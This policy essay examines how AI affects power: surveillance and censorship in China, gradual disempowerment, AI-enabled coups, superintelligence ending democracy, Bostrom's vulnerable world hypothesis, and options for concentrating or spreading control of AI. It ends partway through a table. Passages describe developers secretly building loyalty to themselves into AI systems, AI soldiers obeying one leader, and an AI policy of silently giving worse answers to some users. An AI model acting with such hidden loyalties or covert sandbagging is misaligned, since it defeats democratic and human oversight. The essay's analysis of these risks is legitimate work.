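More advanced AI could also make some of this knowledge unnecessary. If machines did most of the work, much of the practical knowledge Hayek described would be held in systems whose records the owner could copy. The owner would still have to find out what people wanted, unless he no longer needed their work or support and had stopped caring.

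### Controlling a population

The most detailed evidence that AI helps a closed regime control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with purchases of facial-recognition AI by police and other security agencies, which they identified in a database of nearly three million government contracts.

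Local agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Fast-growing cities might have had more of both, so the researchers also looked only at the unrest predicted by local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunderstorms can affect whether people protest, but they give the police no obvious separate reason to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

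Beraja and colleagues also used weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had bought one standard deviation more AI. Where they had bought high-resolution cameras as well, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and the AI that hospitals, schools and banks bought made no clear difference.

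The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, since the results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The agencies also chose where to buy the technology, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways. The researchers ruled out some of these differences as explanations, including recent unrest and police hiring. Together, their tests make it likely that facial recognition suppressed some unrest, but the researchers don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

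Companies that supplied the tools of repression also benefited. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting.

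This is evidence against the idea that dictators always stifle innovation. It also suggests a way out of Caplan's dilemma, in which a totalitarian country either learns from freer ones or falls behind them. But China's AI firms could draw on foreign research and sell in foreign markets in these years, so their success doesn't show that a country cut off from the world could keep up.

Facial recognition is most useful for finding people whom the police already suspect. Picking out future opponents from a whole population is much harder. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose that ten people in a million are real threats, and that a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police raise the bar for suspicion,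 they will miss more real opponents, and if they lower it, they will harass more innocent people, who may then turn against the government.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no improvement in AI can remove this problem. That may be true in principle, but better AI could make it very small. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms, rather than 10,000, in a population of a million. AI agents could also investigate every alarm, a job that overwhelms human analysts. Some regimes would tolerate the false alarms anyway because they care little about harassing innocent people.

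Their argument is stronger about how people respond to surveillance. Once citizens learn which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, so the system's training goes out of date. Officials also misuse the tools. During the Covid pandemic, a colour code on people's phones determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

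These failures of control didn't bring down the regimes. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out across China, and on 7 December the government dropped many of the rules. It also detained or pressured some protesters. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras didn't prevent nationwide protests in January 2026, and the government still needed men who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

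A crude system can also be useful for control. In *AI-tocracy*, a separate study with the same main title, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system from a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed noticeably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which helps with other methods of control.

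### Learning what is going wrong

A government that gets better at controlling people can end up knowing less about what is going wrong. When people protest about unpaid wages or a polluted river, the central government may learn of a problem that local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition deters these protests, the problems remain, but the central government is less likely to hear about them.

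The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating all data in one place had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, but that machine learning might make it their decisive advantage. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could instead deepen a dictator's delusions.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, summarises their reasoning. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic will manipulate it, and a model trained on false figures will produce false results. Machine learning can also reinforce its own errors. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a province as content, so the government sends fewer inspectors there. They record fewer complaints, which makes the next version of the model even more likely to classify the province as content.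 In an open society, journalists or opposition politicians might expose the error. Farrell considers the three men's claims plausible but not proven.

Eddie Yang, another political scientist, has tested a closely related idea he calls the "digital dictator's dilemma". It extends the general problem that frightened people don't tell a ruler what they think. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less useful information their data contain and the worse its AI performs.

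Farrell describes how Yang tested this:

1. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site.
2. He scored how politically sensitive they were, using a model from a Chinese social media company.
3. He ran simulations to see whether more data from the censored site would make such a model better at recognising sensitive posts. It hardly helped.
4. He then added Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter, which the Chinese government didn't censor. This improved the model's accuracy significantly.

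Collecting more of the same data would help little. Suppose, for example, that one post in 100 would criticize the government if people could write freely, but fear reduces this to one in 10,000. A million posts would then contain 100 critical ones instead of 10,000. Collecting 100 million posts would bring the number back to 10,000, but all of these would come from unusually bold or careless people. They wouldn't show how everyone else would write if a crisis made them less afraid.

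People who do criticise the government also disguise what they say. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones. Better language models may be able to decode many of these, but they have no access to opinions that people keep to themselves.

Yang's experiment was about censorship, so it tested only indirectly whether a government can use AI to learn what is going wrong. Both tasks are hampered by a lack of honest data, but a censor needs less of it, because he only has to recognise dangerous posts when they appear. A government that wants to correct its policies has to know what silent people are unhappy about, and why.

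His results also suggest that closed regimes depend on open societies for information. One reader of Farrell's article recalled an old joke that, once communism had conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to know what goods should cost. A closed order that covered the whole world would have no foreign Twitter to learn from. It could train its AI on old records of free discussion, but these would become less relevant over time.

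People ask chatbots questions they would never post in public, so chatbots may offer rulers another source of information. If the police read these conversations, a government could learn a great deal, at least until people found out and became as careful as they are on social media.

Language models also reproduce the censorship under which their developers work. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and other countries 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

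A government can censor the public's chatbots and keep an uncensored one for itself, just as some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. Engineers can fairly easily stop a model from refusing questions, but supplying it with facts that nobody dared to write down is much harder.

Censorship in one country can also affect AI in others. Hannah Waight, Yang and colleagues found text from Chinese state media in a large public training dataset. They also found that commercial models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang writes that propaganda and censorship in closed countries can influence AI built in democracies, while data from democracies make AI more useful for repression. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data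 won't be enough to solve the problem.

AI can discover some bad news that officials hide, such as a failed harvest that is visible in satellite images. During the Great Leap Forward, officials claimed record harvests, and the state took grain from starving villages based on those claims. Better data might have exposed the lie sooner. AI may therefore help a closed government learn more about things that cameras and sensors can measure, such as crops, pollution and traffic, than about what people think.

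But Mao did receive warnings. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed Peng and pressed on. An AI adviser could keep repeating the same warning, but the engineers who trained it would have careers to protect, and after Peng's dismissal few of them would have wanted it to be blunt.

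## Would open societies stay open once AI can do most work?

AI could help closed regimes last, and it could also close societies that are open today. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and protect people's rights, and a society strong enough to restrain the state. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they place free societies in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", which has overpowered society, and an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to govern.

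*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains that the corridor is narrow partly because state and society both keep trying to gain power. New technology can also strengthen one of them faster than the other can respond. Factories, for example, brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social security and collective bargaining. On this view, an open society is stable only as long as people keep restoring the balance between state and society.

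Bullock and colleagues think AGI could upset the balance in either direction. It could make the state too strong by letting officials watch everyone and enforce every law. For example, American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police can decide when to punish it. In 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that did the same thing. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully, and a government that recorded every offence could choose to prosecute only its critics.

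AGI could also make the state too weak, if private groups adopt it faster than governments do. They could use it to hide money, invent identities or organise an insurgency. Law-abiding citizens could also overwhelm an agency. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes how this might happen when officials ask for the public's views on a new rule. Officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once AI can write such letters for everyone, officials can no longer tell who cares, even if every letter comes from a real person. A state could therefore have too much power to watch its citizens and still be unable to find out what they want.

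### From a tax audit to national politics

AGI could make individual government decisions, such as those in tax audits, fairer. An official who finds a small error on a poor family's tax return can decide that it isn't worth pursuing. In the United States, though, software already opens many audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Bullock and colleagues say the software targets these people because their returns are simple enough for its rules, and that Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of the audits. A more capable AI could consider a family's circumstances and also check the complicated returns of the rich.

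The danger would be greater if one AI system made every audit decision for the agency, because whoever wrote its instructions would control every audit in the country. Today, a president who wanted to harass his opponents with audits would need many officials to go along, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. With a single system, he might only need to have its instructions changed.

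Elected politicians are supposed to prevent such abuses, but they might have to rely on AI to explain what the system was doing. Bullock and colleagues hope AI could also strengthen voters' control. One possibility is a "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen that gives the government that person's views on far more questions than a ballot could cover. But a twin that was right 99% of the time would misrepresent the citizen on ten questions out of a thousand, and the citizen might never notice. If the government ran the twins, it could also adjust them to report approval of its policies.

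Better AI doesn't automatically make a state stronger. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a model correctly identified sham companies, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. Such delays may give society time to respond.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

People could lose control of their government without anyone seizing power, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the offices. This dependence could disappear in several steps:

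1. AI does more of the work, so the state collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages.
2. AI systems replace police officers, soldiers and officials who might have refused an order, and help the government to stop protests before they grow.
3. AI drafts and interprets laws, which become too complicated for people to understand or challenge without more AI.
4. Citizens can still vote, but the government loses little by ignoring what they want.

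Each step may look sensible when a government takes it, because AI could reduce crime, corruption and costs. A country that kept people in these jobs might also fall behind its rivals. The changes would reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from AI could use some of their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Citizens could lose much of their bargaining power. Suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 in revenue from people's work. A strike that stops half of this work costs it 40. If AI later generates most of the tax revenue and people's work brings in only 4, the same strike costs the government 2. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Such governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

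People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60. AI raises output to 1,000, wages disappear, and the state pays the former workers 100 in total. They are two-thirds richer, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%, and other people or AI systems decide what most of the economy is used for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

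Carvalho (2025) adds in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites would lose their reasons to share. Throughout history, owners have needed workers, and a country's military power has depended on its population. If AI and robots ended this dependence, elites would gain nothing by supporting a universal basic income and might try to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

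Voting may matter more than this argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work and have little power to strike, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their support because they turn out at elections. So people can lose economic leverage without losing political influence. But pensioners' votes matter only because officials and soldiers obey the winners of elections, and AI could change that too.

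### A coup without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. AI could replace the many people whose help a coup needs today. A head of government might deploy AI soldiers and officials that obey only him. Developers might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

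Viktor Orbán's party lost Hungary's 2026 election after 16 years in power, under election rules that it had designed to keep itself in office. In an analysis presented in Review of Democracy's *Histories and Futures of Liberalism*, Bálint Madlovics and Bálint Magyar argue that Orbán fell because he couldn't use violence against crowds that had already mobilised. This is one interpretation of one election, but if it is right, a leader with a loyal robot police force might have stayed in power. Many human forces have carried out coups or fired on crowds, but they can also change sides, as Romania's army did against Ceauşescu.

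### Freedom at someone else's discretion

The most pessimistic argument concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* assumes that the ASI's makers have succeeded in aligning it. In its example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends the army, the AI defeats it. If Congress orders the agency to hand over the AI, the agency can ignore the order.

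Even if the person in control never did any of this, everyone else would be free only because he allowed it. Philosophers in the republican tradition similarly say that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Such a society would also fail Popper's test for a democracy, because its people could not dismiss their ruler. The essay concludes that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whether a dictatorship or a democracy built it first.

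*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* allows that liberal democracy could survive in two ways. In one, AI improves slowly and many people control it at every stage, so no new system can overpower all the copies of the previous one. In the other, the superintelligence itself protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. But its developers would have to make this commitment impossible to override, so nobody could correct a mistake in it. The AI might also block a better form of government that people had not yet thought of.

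Some readers of the essay replied that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, didn't use it to take over the United States. They thought a project like DARPA's would probably hand control to the government, or that the government would step in first. The comparison is weak because a bomb can't police a city, and Oppenheimer would still have needed an army and a civil service to govern. Handing a superintelligence to the president wouldn't restore the balance, because it would only change who held the power.

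A more serious objection, from another reader, is that several superintelligences might exist at once and could check one another. The essay's argument works only if one person or group becomes dominant.

### The case for liberalism forever

Goldstein and Salib think these pessimists underestimate how well free societies adapt. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that markets governed by democracies remain the best way to run a society, even in a far future with transformative AI and space colonies. They compare the pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth. Marx predicted a crisis, but democracies responded with welfare states, and wages rose far above what they had been in his time.

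They expect a similar response to AI. If AI took most jobs, nearly everyone would want redistribution, because voters don't want to starve. The people who received the redistributed money would still be the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to make what they wanted.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. They point out that Hazem Beblawi's theory of such states applies only when the money comes from abroad and few citizens help to earn it. The theory fits a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, but not a government that taxes privately owned AI, because such a government needs the owners to keep the systems running and pay their taxes. Norway has large oil revenues and its government still answers to voters, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that existing institutions matter more than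 the source of the money.

Goldstein and Salib's other reply uses selectorate theory, which explains leaders' spending by how many supporters they need. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. He can hand it out in cash or build a water system worth $500 to every citizen. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million, so cash wins more support. If he needs 5 million voters, he can give each only $200, so the water system wins more support. Democracies therefore tend to produce more goods that benefit everyone. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if one company owned all the AI, it would be politically easy for voters to have the government seize the company or tax it heavily.

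These replies work only while elections decide who governs. If AI replaced the supporters a leader needs, he could keep the whole $1 billion. AI companies would also be easy to seize, which weakens the claim that a government would depend on AI's owners. Striking workers can withhold their skills, but AI can keep working for whoever takes over its data centres. A government that obeys voters could seize AI companies to share the wealth, while a dictator could seize them to remove the last people able to withhold taxes from him.

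Goldstein and Salib concede several points themselves:

- **Judgement.** Combining millions of votes will improve decisions less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate.
- **Revolt.** Better surveillance could make revolution impossible and so remove one reason for elites to share their wealth. But new technology might also give ordinary people powerful weapons, which would make revolt more dangerous to rulers.
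- **Work.** Human labour could become economically irrelevant. They think this is less certain than pessimists assume, because people might still earn high wages doing work that would be a poor use of an AI's time.
- **Voting.** If AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create enough voters to win. Preventing this might require constitutional limits on AI's share of the vote or on the copying of AI voters.

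Goldstein and Salib also discussed why AGI could make autocracy more competitive in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation. Loyal AI officials and soldiers could remove an autocrat's need for a human winning coalition. Their point comes close to accepting the argument about coups. They think other advantages of democracy will grow, especially the ability to remove bad rulers, because a dictator who lives for centuries could keep a bad policy in place that long. But people's greater need for democracy doesn't make it more likely to survive.

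### Ownership, speed and force

The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different owners for AI. Goldstein and Salib list four possibilities and say democratic politics might work very differently in each. The table applies their reasoning to the bargaining power of ordinary citizens.

| Who owns the AI | Who could cut off the state's revenue | What citizens could still use |
|---|---|---|
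| The government owns one dominant system | Nobody outside the government | Votes, if the government honours them |
| A few companies compete | The companies | Votes, to tax or regulate the companies |
| Most people own cheap, capable systems | Millions of citizens | Votes and the threat to withhold taxes |
| AI systems own themselves | The AI systems | Votes, unless AI voters outnumber people |

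Goldstein and Salib argue that ownership of AI depends partly on policy, because people who receive generous payments can buy a share of it. Citizens would then regain some of the leverage they had lost as workers. But they need leverage to win those payments in the first place, and they have it now, while the economy still needs their work. Voters who secure a share of AI's profits before AI replaces them may keep it afterwards, but if they wait, only their votes will protect them.

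The speed of AI progress determines how much time democracies have to respond. In a country that votes every four years, a transition lasting twenty years gives voters about five chances to change course, while one lasting two years may give them none. Fast progress also makes it more likely that one group will become dominant, a condition that the argument about superintelligence requires. Goldstein and Salib's comparison with industrialisation is reassuring only if the AI transition is slow enough for democracies to respond, as they did to factories over several generations.

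Kulveit and colleagues' argument still applies if progress is slow, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. People might accept each small loss of influence, and several elections would not help if voters never saw a reason to object. The argument does depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while governments still needed many human workers and soldiers, citizens would keep some of their leverage.

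Whether open societies stay open depends most on who controls armed force. Goldstein and Salib show why voters would demand redistribution and why an elected government would probably provide it. They don't show why a leader with a loyal AI army would hold another election. Kulveit and colleagues show that citizens could lose their economic leverage, but not that they would then lose their power as voters. Goldstein and Salib's optimism is reasonable, even in a country where few people work, if the police and army continue to obey the winners of elections. Broad ownership of AI will not protect anybody for long if the police and army obey one person regardless of election results.

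### AI in elections

If AI replaces workers, votes may become citizens' main source of power, so it matters whether AI can corrupt elections first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The calls urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the presidential primary.

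AI was much more common in the 2026 US midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in its first count in May. The researchers found them through news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs, so they missed any ad that looked real and drew no attention. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that the number of known ads had passed 200 by late October and that no federal rules governed them.

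Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads over the election. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The analysts quoted in Javaid's NPR article, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), thought the ads made little difference, partly because many were absurd, such as one that showed Democratic politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. Javaid reports that James Talarico, a Democrat whom opponents often targeted with deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings), won the Senate race in Texas.

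This is weak evidence about what the ads did. Republicans may have lost for other reasons, and some might have lost by more without the ads. Nobody randomly assigned the ads to districts, which would have made their effect measurable. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire on the candidates they promote, because Americans distrust AI. That distrust may not keep protecting voters if they can't tell that AI made an ad. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NPR that they won't be able to tell by 2028. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, but not all of these laws require a disclaimer.

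AI may persuade people more effectively through conversation than through advertising. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The models changed people's opinions most when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot. But people already ask chatbots about politics, so the companies that train the most popular ones may have more influence than any campaign.

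The midterms don't settle the argument between Goldstein and Salib and the pessimists. People still ran the campaigns, counted the votes and commanded the police, and the argument is about a future in which AI could do all of this. AI can damage elections well before then by making voters doubt what is real, a worry experts raise in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). A politician caught taking a bribe on video could call the recording a fake. If enough voters believed him, he would stay in office, even though their votes still counted and the press was free to show the video.

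## Should the most capable AI be held by few or by many?

Spreading AI widely could help prevent whoever controls it from becoming immune to elections and revolts. But an open society also has to survive its own inventions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some inventions may be too dangerous for many people to have, and that a society might then need mass surveillance and world government to survive. If he is right, openness could itself cause instability.

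### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

His main example is nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would have discovered it anyway. Governments might have confiscated glass and raided homes, but they would still have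 lost many cities.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three current conditions changes. The conditions are that states can't reliably stop every small group, no world body can reliably make states cooperate, and people and governments have widely varying motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure it is false.

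Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Near-perfect policing |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear war that the first side to strike would survive | A world authority |
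| 2b | Millions of people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | A world authority that makes states act |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of its danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by everyone who could use it |

AI could create more than one of these vulnerabilities. It might help an amateur make a pathogen, which would be type 1. In Bostrom's own AI example, which is type 2a, the leading developer in a race must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

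He considers four remedies. Stopping all research would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, though it makes sense to avoid especially dangerous lines of work. Changing people's motives would help little against a type 1 vulnerability. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because, with many possible weapons, one person could still cause the destruction. That leaves policing and global governance.

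Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A world authority would deal with countries that refused to take part. He adds that governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it, since a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction without warning.

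### Could the cure be worse?

Bostrom calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. As one safeguard, he suggests a system that works only when several independent bodies consent. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

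Whether few or many should hold the most capable AI depends partly on the severity of the disaster that concentrating control would prevent. Losing 15% of humanity would mean more than a billion deaths, but the survivors could rebuild, as Europeans did after the Black Death killed at least a third of them. Nobody could undo a permanent world dictatorship, and even a small yearly chance of a world authority turning into one would add up over the centuries. Running that risk is easier to justify to stop a weapon that could kill everyone than to stop one that could destroy some cities.

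Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. He points out that states have carried out the worst massacres in history, and that a global one would have a motive to crush dissent. He would rather rely on antidotes, such as better vaccines or protective equipment that could make an engineered virus harmless. Faster and broader research would find them sooner.

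Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that Tabarrok had overstated how far Bostrom recommends surveillance. They added that discovering an antidote isn't the same as deploying it. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while defenders may need protection everywhere, all the time. Tabarrok answered that an antidote counts only if it is cheap enough. For example, a virus costing $5 per infection might require a vaccine costing $1 per dose. But under that definition, nobody can be confident that every weapon has an antidote. The order of discovery also matters. If each weapon and its antidote were equally likely to come first, the chance of the antidote coming first for ten weapons in a row would be about 1 in 1,000.

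Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that repression produces some of the people who want to destroy everything. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and by Bostrom's reasoning the number of such people makes little difference to the risk. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid developing the catastrophic ones.

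Such a map might miss the worst dangers. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea would seem absurd. Yet anyone who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide.

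### Can defence stay ahead?

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to reduce such dangers without a world authority. He called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". People would speed up the development of technologies that protect them without giving anyone power over others, such as air filters that remove viruses, software that is hard to hack and local energy supplies. Buterin thought freedom does better where defence is easier than attack. One of his examples was Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer.

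Bostrom had already suggested developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He thought this could buy time, but it would not be enough if attack remained easier than defence even after both technologies were fully developed. Nielsen adds that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protection profitable. If a company cleans the air in a station, everyone who passes through benefits, whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little protection. Nielsen suggests taxes on technologies that put others at risk, perhaps including an "AI danger tax".

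Defensive acceleration suits an open society because many people can work on it without anyone's permission. But some government still has to pay for the protection or collect the tax. And if AI provides the best defences, people still have to decide who gets it.

### Four ways to hold the most capable AI

Adding another holder of a dangerous technology makes misuse more likely but domination less likely. If each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is 1% with one holder, about 5% with five and practically 100% with a thousand. But if one of several holders tries to seize power, the others may be able to stop it, while a single holder has no rivals.

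Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their companies' AGI efforts into one project. Western companies would no longer race one another, although teams within the project might. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling computing power could increase the American lead, leaving time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. For example, if the United States were six months ahead but needed a year to make its system safe, a merger that extended the lead to 18 months would give it enough time. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. Pausing would also be politically harder if the project had been founded to beat China.

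The effect of a merger on theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to maintain and more money to spend on them, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer experts outside the project would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It could promise to allow outside scrutiny and sell access to those systems, but it would no longer lose business to a rival if it broke that promise. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would make a coup easier.

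Competition between several firms gives each of them a reason to expose the others' failures and to sell AI to the public, but it also pressures them to cut corners on safety. Forethought thinks regulation could remove much of that pressure, which assumes that governments can write and enforce good rules in time. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, point out that if one private firm pulls far ahead, its AI would answer to its chief executive, or at best to its board and largest shareholders. They expect a government to take over before that happens, probably in haste.

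MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI in effect becomes a world government. They think that if this is a serious possibility, it strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democracies. The arrangement would be temporary, so that the members could design something better later. Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, set a precedent by starting under interim agreements. Each country's share of the votes in the AI project would be fixed, because otherwise a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

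They illustrate the benefit with a simple model. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, one leader in sole charge poses a 20% risk. If four leaders all have to agree, the risk is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four leaders' chances are independent. If a war scare or a worldwide political movement had a 2% chance of making all four want autocracy, the risk would be more than ten times as high. One reader also objected that people in democracies often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, so the four countries' politics might merge into one contest that a single faction could win.

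The model also assumes that members can stop one another. If all the data centres were in the United States, an American president could seize them whatever the other three leaders wanted. MacAskill and Hadshar warn of another danger, that the countries left out might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up or even attack the project. They therefore propose giving those countries a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

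Wide release is the option furthest from control by a few. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. No government or company can cut off people who already have a copy, and researchers can study the model without permission. But users can also remove its safeguards, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Open-weight models don't make everyone equal either, because whoever owns the most chips can run far more copies.

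In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes a position between secrecy and general release. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to a few companies deciding who may work on the technology. Anthropic, for example, had adopted a policy under which its AI could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. He compares AI research to medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons, with advanced models and enough computing power for independent scientists.

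| Arrangement | Misuse | Racing | Abuse of power | Recovery from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
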